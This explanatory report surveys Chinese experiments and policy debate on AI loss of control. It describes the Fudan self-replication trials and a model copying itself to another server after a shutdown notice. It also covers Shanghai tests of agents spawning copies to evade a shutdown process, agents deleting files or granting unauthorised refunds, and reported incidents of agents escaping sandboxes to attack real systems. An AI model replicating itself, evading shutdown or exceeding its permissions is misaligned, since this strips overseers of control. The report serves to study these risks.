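Chinese researchers have tested whether AI systems cross the Beijing red line on self-replication. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two popular models had already crossed it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since run more elaborate tests and reached a less alarming conclusion. Other researchers put language models in charge of simulated robots and record whether the models carry out dangerous orders. Chinese concern about losing control of AI therefore has some experimental support, though each experiment covers only a small part of the problem.

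### The Fudan trials

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 70B from the American company Meta and Qwen2.5 72B from China's Alibaba. A language model only produces text, so the researchers connected each one to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and shows it the results. They told each system to replicate itself on the same machine and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded only if the system produced a second, working copy that could keep running without the original.

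Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Both could clearly do the task, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of how often. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for Qwen and from about 24% to 76% for Llama, so the gap between them may be partly luck.

Many of the failures came from basic errors. In three trials Llama found no way to copy itself, and it sometimes started a dummy program in place of the model. In another failed trial, a system ended the attempt by shutting down its own model while trying to fix a suspected conflict. Neither model ever refused the order, which the researchers took as a sign that the developers may not have trained them to refuse such orders.

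*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) extended the experiment to 32 models from nine families, again with ten trials each. The task was also harder, because the copy now had to run in a separate container, a sealed software environment that behaves much like another computer. The system had to log in to the container and then install software that the researchers had deliberately left out. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

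Eleven of the 32 systems replicated at least once according to the paper's abstract, or nine according to its discussion section. The highest success rate was 70%. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30% of its trials. Success generally rose with a model's score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability (correlation 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 replicated.

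The count of 11 may be too low. A system with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so some of the models that never succeeded may have had the ability. Developers released all 32 models between May 2024 and January 2025 and have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

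### A prepared machine and the outside world

Making a copy on a machine that researchers have prepared falls far short of surviving in the outside world. In the second study, the Fudan team supplied the login details, the container and a graphics processor reserved for the copy. The system also had access to its own files, because it ran on an open-weight model stored on the same server.

In 2023 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set out what a system would need to do to sustain itself without people: earn money, use it to obtain computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy failed. The Fudan trials tested installation and some of the ability to adapt. Pan and colleagues list "resource acquisition" as the first milestone, but in their experiment the system logged in with details the researchers had provided. Nobody was looking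 for the copy, and the time limit stood in for the period before a human supervisor would notice an escape.

The container also ran on the same physical server as the original. The copy had its own software and processor, but unplugging the server would have stopped both. Before the 2024 trials, the researchers had seen a system copy itself between two computers on a local network, and they moved to a single isolated machine for safety. That was the right decision, but it means most of the evidence comes from the easier case. *SOCK* (2025), a later replication benchmark, treats copying to another machine as substantially more complex and more relevant to risk than copying a file locally. The eight models tested succeeded on 65% of model-task combinations.

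Pan and colleagues reply that obtaining resources and replicating are separate abilities that researchers can test separately. Users already give agents access to other computers, such as to help manage servers, and an agent may come across stored login details while doing another task. A malicious person could also supply everything the Fudan team did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models were far from self-replication, but they had tested only parts of the task. They also had not published their scaffolds in enough detail for others to check, and a weak scaffold can make a capable model look incapable.

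This is a good defence of running the experiment, but it gives less support to the first paper's title. These systems arguably crossed the Beijing red line if it is read literally. But a copy that lasts only until somebody checks the server is a nuisance. The danger the signatories had in mind depends on copies that find their own computing power and avoid discovery, and the Fudan trials did not measure either ability.

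These results also give little evidence of what a system would do unasked. The second study includes one test of this, in which the researchers showed a system running on Qwen2.5 72B a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to keep the system in persistent operation and preserve its ongoing processes. It copied itself to another server. Pan and colleagues describe this as self-exfiltration (a model moving its own files elsewhere) without explicit instructions. That description is accurate in a narrow sense, but the order to stay in operation strongly hinted at copying, and they describe a successful run without reporting how often it happened.

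In another trial, the system deleted existing files when the target machine had too little disk space. This is worrying because it shows that a system can do damage without resisting anyone.

The researchers needed open-weight models, so they could not test the strongest commercial ones. An agent built on one of OpenAI's models sends its requests to OpenAI's servers, and a copy of that agent would do the same, so OpenAI could stop both by cutting off access. The researchers argue that if weaker models can replicate, the risk is already serious. Stronger models would probably do at least as well at the technical steps, but a company's most valuable model files are protected by security that no Fudan system had to get past.

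### Green, yellow and red in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have a more graduated scheme, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which was first published in July 2025 and had reached version 2.0 by November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scheme's red lines are unacceptable outcomes and its yellow lines are early-warning indicators that call for stronger safety and security measures. Version 2.0 has specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

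Assessors place a model by looking at the environment in which it runs, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can copy itself to another computer may need only monitoring when it runs on a sealed test machine. The same model would need much stricter treatment as an agent with administrator rights over a cloud provider's servers.

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines loss of control much as Western researchers do, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On the project's website, the framework distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which human oversight gradually declines. The supply chain described in the previous section, which only an AI system could still run, is an example of the passive form.

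The project evaluates seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical knowledge, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by groups of agents. Self-replication, scheming and uncontrolled research relate mainly to the active form. None of the seven evaluations directly measures the gradual decline of oversight, and a test of a model probably could not, because the decline happens in the organisations that use the model.

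Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first risk report, found that no recent model had crossed a red line. For self-replication and scheming, most models were in the green zone and certain reasoning models were in the yellow zone. The abstract gives a single rating for both risks, so it does not show which risk put the reasoning models in the yellow zone.

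This seems to contradict the Fudan papers, one of which had appeared only four months earlier, because the two groups measured different things. Fudan ordered its systems to replicate and counted successes. The Shanghai laboratory told its agents to keep an online service from being overloaded and watched whether they copied themselves in the process. Larger models within a family tended to carry more risk, but some very capable models stayed within their limits. Threatening to shut agents down could restore their intention to replicate even when replication was prohibited. Citations of Chinese findings on "the red line" should therefore specify whose definition was used and whether the test measured ability or behaviour.

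The companion framework for open-weight models, which Tse and colleagues wrote with the developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), omits loss of control. They say there is no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes this risk worse, and they promise to add it if evidence appears. The Fudan experiments might be such evidence, because a model can make a fully independent copy of itself only if it can reach its own weights, and an open model on a user's computer usually can. Anybody can already download those weights, so another copy arguably adds little to the risk of theft. That argument is less persuasive when applied to running copies that nobody supervises.

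### Copying under threat of shutdown

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's February risk report, added a more hostile test. An agent provided a service on a computer cluster and had orders to keep it continuously available, while an automated process kept shutting down the agent's running copies to free up resources. Starting more copies in the same place helped only temporarily. To succeed, the agent had to set itself up separately, where the process would not reach it. The report uses the same four milestones as *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), from noticing that something is wrong to confirming that a new copy has solved the problem.

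Of the 21 model variants tested, 18 started at least one new copy in some trials, but 14 never completed the move. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Started a new copy | Completed the move | Expanded beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
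| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The agents that Liu and colleagues describe as facing "existential threats" and trying to escape could be described more plainly as doing their job, some of them badly. A human engineer with the same orders would also have moved the service. In one trial, Qwen2.5 72B kept adding copies to the doomed group. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved the service successfully, detected that the old group was still shrinking, and created another, unnecessary service. These look like mistakes about whether the task was finished rather than evidence of a wish to survive.

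The extra copying could still cause harm. Four of the models in the table went beyond three copies in at least 70% of their trials, and an operator would have to find and stop the extra copies whatever had caused them. The test suggests that an agent could create unwanted copies by taking an ordinary instruction too far.

The commercial models' scores need a further qualification. Claude performed best in the Shanghai test, but Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so each new "copy" was presumably a copy of the program that sends requests to Anthropic. Anthropic could disable all such copies at once, so they would not count as self-replication under the Fudan definition.

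The report tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for other risks, but the newest models in its replication test date from about May 2025, so it doesn't show whether later models complete the move more often. Indirect evidence suggests they would. Earlier evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and others attributed failures partly to models losing track of long tasks or being unable to recover from errors. Britain's AI Security Institute, which includes simplified self-replication in its own tests, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%, and a model that can finish such a task has overcome much of what stopped the models of 2024.

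Other Chinese groups are also testing for severe risks. Concordia's monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological and chemical risks and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*). Zeng Yi, one of the signatories in Beijing, co-wrote *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents another set of tests as a framework for evaluating frontier risks.

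### Agents that pick up bad habits

The 2026 risk report also covers systems that learn after release. China's science ministry wants extra supervision for robots that do this. Liu and colleagues let 11 newer models save tools they had written and reuse them in later tasks. The rate of unsafe outcomes was zero before this change, but afterwards the models did something unsafe in 24% to 56% of sensitive tasks. When they could also fetch outside code containing malicious instructions, the rate was 82% to 95%.

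Memory had a similar effect. Agents that could look back on past successes learned shortcuts, such as offering refunds that nobody had authorised. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers in customer service rose from 0% to 100%. A reminder to be careful cut the model's rate to zero in sales but changed nothing in customer service. Reminders against malicious code reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 95% to 3%, but that of ByteDance's Doubao only from 88% to 83%.

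Some of these figures rest on few cases. The test of reused tools had only 25 tasks, so each task accounts for four percentage points, and another AI model judged whether each outcome was unsafe. But the rise from zero is too large and too consistent to be explained by the small sample or the AI judge. This result supports the science ministry's caution about robots that keep learning. A warehouse robot that builds up a library of its own routines might acquire an unsafe one in the same way, although the study did not test robots.

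A different experiment was more reassuring. The researchers let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote their own core instructions. The team then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and attacked each model 30 times with hidden commands. All four resisted at least slightly better than before, and successful attacks on the weakest fell from 16 to 10. Liu and colleagues suspect that the agents had read an unusual number of posts about security. If so, the improvement depended on what the agents happened to read, which an operator could not rely on.

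### Robots that obey dangerous orders

Tests of language models in robots examine whether a machine follows instructions it should refuse. *SafeAgentBench* (2024), the first benchmark of this kind, gives a language model an instruction and has it plan the steps for a robot in a simulated environment. Some instructions are openly hazardous and others only implicitly so. For example, an order to set fire to a curtain would be openly hazardous, while an order to heat up food would be implicitly hazardous if the food were in a metal tin.

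Even the best models struggled to reject hazardous tasks. Replacing the model with a more capable one improved the robot's planning but barely improved its awareness of danger. In the Fudan tests, replication became more common as general ability rose. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't establish a common trend, but both give reason to doubt that models automatically become more cautious as they become more capable.

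The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a larger benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately, which helps to show where agents fail. Its task suite, Safe-Verse, has 45 adversarial scenarios with 1,350 hazardous tasks and 9,900 instructions, covering risks to people, surroundings and the robot itself. According to the survey, many agents notice a hazard but fail to act on it. For example, a robot might correctly report that a child is standing by the stove and then plan to carry boiling water past her. Better cameras would not prevent this, because the robot has already seen the child. The survey also describes SafeMind, a project that tests planners for such failures and tries ways to correct them.

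Researchers can simulate thousands of dangerous tasks without hurting anyone, but the results don't translate directly into accident rates. A real robot may be too weak or clumsy to carry out a harmful plan, or it may drop a pan while carrying out a safe one. The hardware also has its own protections, such as a speed limit near people, which work even when the plan is bad.

More importantly for loss of control, SafeAgentBench gives credit for refusing. A robot that refuses to put a metal tin in the microwave is safer than one that obeys, but it may not stop when a person tells it to. A developer who trained a robot only to refuse more often could make it less likely to stop. The science ministry's requirement of "stoppable" control would need a separate test.

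### Copying software and maintaining hardware

Both Fudan papers begin with John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself. One of his models was a machine that floated among spare parts and assembled them into another machine. The Fudan systems copied files onto a server that people had built, powered and cooled. The robot benchmarks involve bodies, or at least simulated ones, but they test whether a planner handles dangerous tasks safely. None of these studies tests whether an AI system can keep hardware running without people, let alone make more of it.

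For such a test, researchers could close off a room with 100 servers, spare parts and a few robots controlled by an AI system, and count how often a technician had to go in. As an invented example, suppose each server breaks down once every five years on average. If nobody repairs anything, half the servers will have failed after about three and a half years. If the robots fix nine in ten breakdowns, that will take about 35 years, provided the electricity, spare parts and robots last that long.

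The next step would be to test that proviso. The robots would wear out much sooner than that, so the researchers would have to see whether the robots could repair one another, and then take away the stock of parts. Any AI system would presumably fail at that stage, because replacing a processor requires a chip factory and all its suppliers. Knowing how far each generation of machines got would still be useful, because that determines how long people could stop an AI system by abandoning its hardware.

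Companies may already have some of these figures, since buyers of repair robots will want to know how often the robots need help. But success rates on single jobs, like those in MIIT's planning form, do not show how much of the other work in a building still needs a technician.

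## What Chinese officials, security analysts and researchers say about loss of control

Officials and their advisers decide what laboratory test results mean for policy. In 2023 Chinese officials spoke of "unpredictable" risks. By September 2026, an official at the CAC, the internet regulator, was saying that extreme loss-of-control risk had begun to appear. Chinese officials and security analysts mostly cite incidents at American companies as examples of the danger. At least one foreign newspaper has read more into their words than the Chinese text contains. Chinese researchers disagree about how close the danger is and what to do about it.

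### The leadership's wording, 2023 to 2026

China called for "controllable" AI well before its leaders spoke of losing control. In October 2023 the government warned of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" in the English text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Chinese text, which the security site Secrss carries, asked states to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, and asked suppliers to obey the laws of every country where they sell AI. "Controllable" could therefore mean only that a national regulator can govern a system, not that the system could never escape its operators' control.

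At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping asked for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and put applications first. Zhang Xin, in the Global Times op-ed *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, quotes another line from the session, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. Zhang's own list of risks starts with biased algorithms and ends with "even" technological loss of control. Zhang then accuses some Western countries of using AI to hold others back.

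Ministers and regulators used similar language that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, calling for legal "red lines and high lines" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (China Daily, 2025). These red lines would be ordinary legal limits, not the prohibited capabilities on the scientists' list from Beijing. Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, said that AI must not depart from the direction of human progress. Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, told another session that AI development would remain a priority from 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

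Xi went further in Shanghai in July 2026, in the speech where he called for keeping AI under human control. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee security when algorithms take part in decisions. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) opened with these questions in November. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* that Xi also named technological loss of control as a risk. Xi's rhetorical questions are not binding, but once he has used a phrase, a junior official can put it in a draft rule without having to defend it.

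### A regulator says the risk has appeared

The bluntest official statement came from Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, at a press conference on 1 September 2026. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that she listed five kinds of AI risk. Under the second, she said that leaps in model capability had brought extreme loss-of-control risk into view, and she called for "high vigilance". As evidence, she cited a series of incidents that large technology companies had recently disclosed, in which agents got around sandboxes during safety evaluations and attacked real production systems without authorisation.

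In 2024, the TC260 committee described loss of control as a future risk. Wang presented it as a risk with recent examples, and she was speaking in Chinese to promote an annual domestic cybersecurity campaign. But she grouped it with models' growing ability to find software flaws, which suggests that her bureau sees runaway agents largely as a new kind of hacking problem. That view is reasonable for the incidents of 2026, in which the agents broke into computers.

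Wang's fifth risk was "technological hegemony". She accused certain countries of imposing export controls and inventing unfavourable test reports to smear other countries' models. She therefore accepted test results that American companies reported about their own models, but rejected some that foreigners published about rivals' models. This distinction is defensible up to a point, because companies have little reason to invent failures of their own. But Wang did not say which reports were false, and a regulator who dismisses foreign tests in general will find it hard to learn from them.

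### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*. The Los Angeles Times summarised it as a warning that runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

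The Chinese text doesn't support that summary. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on the financial site JRJ, sets out at length the six risks Chen named, and none of them is an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

| Chen's risk | His main examples | Who causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattack | Models such as Claude Mythos that speed up the search for software flaws | States and groups that have such models |
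| Espionage and leaks | Data-mining by foreign agencies, and Chinese users who give foreign AI products sensitive data | Spies and careless users |
| Monopoly | Export controls, closed ecosystems | Countries ahead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability | Several parties, while the law lags behind |
| War | AI that helps to identify targets in the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel | Armed forces |

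In the first row, the threat to Party rule comes from people who use AI for propaganda. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reads it the same way, concluding that Chen sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. An AI system fully controlled by a hostile agency would worry him as much as one that nobody could stop.

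The American official may still be right about what Chinese officials think privately, which nobody can check from a magazine article. But the official spoke anonymously while the Trump administration was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and the claim that Beijing was frightened would have supported one side of that dispute.

Chen's proposals would also be of some use against runaway systems. He wants a supervision platform for AI security, better monitoring and early warning, and regular guidance on avoiding risks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he called for faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. A platform that spots unusual network traffic would detect an attack whether a foreign agency ordered it or an AI agent started it without being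 told to. Neither account mentions shutting systems down or limiting their capabilities.

*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) includes an English translation of the part of the article where Chen sorts Xi's guidance into eight points. The first makes AI a strategic industry, and the second calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Every product has to meet a baseline requirement, but having one is not in itself a reason to slow the industry down.

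### The charge of fearmongering

The same month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said the American approach would only disrupt global AI governance. The Los Angeles Times described this as a defensive response to an American debate about AI safety, which an AI researcher's warning had set off.

The two ministries' positions are compatible. Chen blamed hostile foreigners for most of the danger and did not warn of runaway AI, a fear the foreign ministry mocked. The foreign ministry blamed Washington for the tone of the debate, but it did not deny that AI could escape control. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards against that on 15 September.

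Chen's article was not necessarily a reply to anything in America. According to etnet, it also appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026. A minister's signed article usually takes weeks to prepare, so he had probably finished it before the September debate began. Bloomberg saw no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing and noted that he did not mention American calls for a slowdown.

*中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), shown by the state broadcaster CCTV in early October, presented AI as a serious danger caused by Americans. The presenters said public anxiety in the United States had a flavour of "AI doomsday", as if such fears were foreign to China. But they also compared the threat from AI to that from nuclear weapons, and showed Geoffrey Hinton explaining that no country wants AI to take over. They told viewers how an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI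 noticed only in August and informed Australia on 10 September.

### Liu Chong's alternative to red lines

Liu Chong has made the most developed Chinese proposal for dealing with the United States on these risks. He directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), a South Korean report based on the South China Morning Post, set out his argument on 30 September, a few days after Xi and Trump agreed on a channel for talking about AI incidents.

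Liu doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology changes so fast. He wants a dynamic system in which the response becomes stronger or weaker as the risk changes, rather than abstract red lines. He also would not try to write comprehensive rules for "superintelligence" all at once, because its risks are changing quickly too. He thinks the two countries should first agree on what the new risks are and build trust from there.

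For that they need a shared vocabulary that governments, companies and researchers all understand. Liu gives three questions that it should answer:

- At what point does a system's independent behaviour become dangerous autonomy?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- When should developers slow down or stop training because the risk has grown?

The third is striking from a think tank close to the security services, because it allows for the possibility that stopping might sometimes be right. Neither country would have to copy the other's industrial policy or hand over core technology or model parameters. Liu wants this minimal cooperation to continue even if competition gets worse.

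As an invented example, such a scale might have four levels for agents that copy themselves. At level 1, an agent exceeds its permissions inside a test and the developer records it. At level 2, the agent reaches a real computer outside the test, and the developer's government tells the other government within a day. At level 3, the agent has made copies that the developer cannot account for, so the developer withdraws the model. At level 4, the copies resist removal, and developers in both countries suspend training of similar models until they understand why. The two governments could move level 3 behaviour down to level 2 if researchers found a reliable way to trace copies, or up to level 4 if agents learned to earn money and rent servers.

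On a literal reading, the models in the Fudan laboratory crossed the Beijing red line on self-replication in 2024. Nobody shut them down, and a rule is hard to revive once people have ignored it. Liu's approach would still be useful in later cases.

The weakness of a scale like Liu's is that governments can raise or lower the levels. A company close to an important breakthrough will argue that its safeguards have improved and that level 3 should now be level 2, and its government may want to agree. Crossing a fixed line is at least embarrassing. The two approaches can be combined, as in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines. A scale like Liu's could have a top level that neither government may move alone.

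Liu also wants American companies to disclose first. He argues that most of the leading American models are closed, which worries outsiders, and that a handful of companies should not decide how the world governs AI. The best-known incidents of 2026 did happen at American companies. But a company can publish its model's weights and still hide what its agents did during training. If only American companies report incidents, and Chinese officials cite the reports as proof of American recklessness, those companies will have less reason to keep reporting.

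A fairer arrangement would apply the same reporting threshold to both sides. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, considers a shared threshold a practical necessity. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, which is close to Liu's second question.

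Finally, Liu asks countries to treat mature, widely usable safety tools as public goods. This would help countries without their own AI laboratories and give Chinese companies access to safety methods developed in the United States.

Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, makes a different argument in *中美AI博弈*, a commentary for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. She lists hallucination and loss of control among the risks that countries leading in AI will face first, and she counts both China and the United States among them. She suggests that the two notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. She also wants international rules that would cap the intensity of their rivalry or set "red lines" for it. Her red lines would restrain states, for example by limiting military uses and keeping crisis channels open, so she and her CICIR colleague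 use the phrase in different senses.

Neither analyst speaks for the ministry. Chen's article contains nothing like Liu's scale, and think tanks often float ideas that officials can later drop.

### Researchers who take extreme risk seriously

The Chinese scientists best known abroad for these warnings have been consistent. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Yao, Xue and Zeng also signed the joint statements, so their views are better evidence of what well-connected experts may say openly in China than of how many colleagues agree with them.

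Others have had less attention in the West. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He was hopeful about them then, though he admitted that nobody knew whether people would "encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One of the six was Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. The seven identified three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness".

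Logogram, a newsletter on Chinese AI, finds the paper muddled. The paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph. It uses "consciousness" sometimes for an ability that makes learning efficient and sometimes for whatever makes a system evade control. The same confusion persisted three years later, when TC260 listed self-awareness alongside self-replication.

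Huang signed the 2023 open letter in support of a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two years later he said the right answer was to speed up defences, comparing this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear that is too sharp. He has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but doubts this will happen. His own academy has not produced much safety research, according to Logogram.

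Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has backed his statements with more resources. His "45-degree law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Safety has no agreed unit, however, so nobody can measure whether the rates match. Logogram is unconvinced that SafeWork-R1, Zhou's example of a model that is safe by design, differs much from models trained in the usual way, but it credits his laboratory with much of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

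### Caution, suspicion and development first

Many Chinese experts accept the risk but resist the more alarming conclusions. Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at CAICT, the industry ministry's academy, signed the scientists' statement in Shanghai in 2025. In October 2026 she wrote in *AI越界警示*, an article for a Xinhua newspaper, that recent incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. Some tests were run with the protections that ordinary users get switched off. She added that behaviour that looks like deception doesn't show human-like intent, although it can still do damage.

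She said CAICT, a body under the industry ministry, had tried to reproduce the incidents described in the American reports. Under certain conditions, some frontier models did exceed their authority and attack real systems. She did not name the models or give success rates, which limits the value of the result.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, doubts that complete control is compatible with intelligence. He argues that intelligent machines need some freedom and initiative. In 2022 he dismissed the risk of AI-made weapons and was more worried about deepfake fraud. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

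The suspicion that safety is a pretext for containing China is common, but it is usually limited to complaints about access to technology. Chen and Zhang Xin object that some countries restrict Chinese access for political reasons or in the name of national security. Neither says that loss of control is made up, and Zhang lists it as a real risk. American companies reinforce the suspicion. Sarah Heck, head of public policy at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the United States must keep its lead because "you cannot do safety from second place". Someone in Beijing could easily conclude that American safety policy requires China to stay behind.

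Officials such as Wu Dong hold that development comes first and that governance has to make it possible. Academics have given development and security more equal weight. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao Xu, 2025) describes the aim as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against unchecked development. The official position on open models is mixed. Chen criticised closed ecosystems and called for achievements to be shared openly, but he also warned that popular open-source agents could let strangers take over a user's device.

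All these statements come from a country where contradicting the Party is risky. Logogram advises assuming that prominent experts will not publicly oppose a settled policy, and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. Where the leadership has not made up its mind, experts can speak much more freely, and their choice of topics is some evidence of what they think. Most of the statements Logogram cites were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often at events with only Chinese people in the audience, so they are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners.

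### What they say about robots

Zhang Bo, who once worked on a national expert group for intelligent robots, recalled in 2022 that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as clever as people. "Unexpectedly", he said, they had already lost control while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, which is a problem however intelligent the robot is.

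Few officials have taken up the point. Neither Wang's list of five risks nor Chen's list of six includes robots. Hu mentions them in one sentence, saying that when agents connect to robots and intelligent equipment, the harm spreads from data and computer systems to production and people's physical safety. She concludes that assessors should look at a model together with the systems it is connected to and the permissions it has. By that standard, a model that is acceptable as an office assistant could be unacceptable for operating a crane.

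Her remedies also make sense for robots. She recommends that a person confirm any operation on production equipment, and that a check outside the model be able to halt the task and withdraw the model's permissions. She writes that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for isolating the network. In a factory, the equivalent would be locking the chemical store as well as telling the robot to stay out.

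Officials discuss only the hijacking of software. Wang said that an attacker who took over an agent with wide permissions could use it to break into a network or to spy. The attacker could presumably also control a robot that the agent was running, but she did not say this.

Military commentary focuses on other countries' forces. Chen described AI's key role in the war with Iran. CCTV relayed a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that the military had prepared to board the ship. An officer rechecked the analyst's report just before the operation and found the mistake. Human oversight worked in this case, though only narrowly, and no robot was involved. The CCTV programme's segment on military AI did not discuss China's own armed forces.

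These officials and researchers discuss job losses as a problem of AI in general. Wang said that AI was reducing demand for traditional labour. According to Cowhig, the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan promotes robots in industry and as consumer goods. None of these officials and researchers argues that replacing workers with robots could also remove people's last means of stopping an AI system.

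### What surveys can add

Polls suggest that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. The question was also about products and services, so people who agreed may still fear an AI system that cannot be turned off.

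In April 2024, Nick Corvino and a colleague surveyed just over 1,000 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities. About 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, but the students rated AI as less likely to cause human extinction than nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters or pandemics.

These students attend the country's two most selective universities, and they answered two years before the incidents of 2026. Some respondents may also give the answer they think the authorities prefer. That would tend to raise support for regulation and for AI itself, since both are official policy, so the low score for extinction is probably closer to what respondents believe. Neither poll measures what working AI researchers think.

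### Alarm or diplomacy

Chinese officials talk about loss of control more than they did before 2024. One common explanation is that the incidents of 2026 frightened them. The other is that talking about it helps China in diplomacy by making China look responsible and the United States reckless.

| | If alarm is the cause | If diplomacy is the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A rise after July 2026 | Peaks around summits | A rise from 2024, and the bluntest words in September 2026 |
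| Audience | Chinese officials and companies | Foreigners | Wang, Chen and Hu wrote or spoke in Chinese for domestic outlets |
| Duties | New rules for Chinese developers | Demands on other countries | Both |
| Development | Some slowing of risky work | No slowing | AI stays a priority to 2030, and robot output is growing fast |

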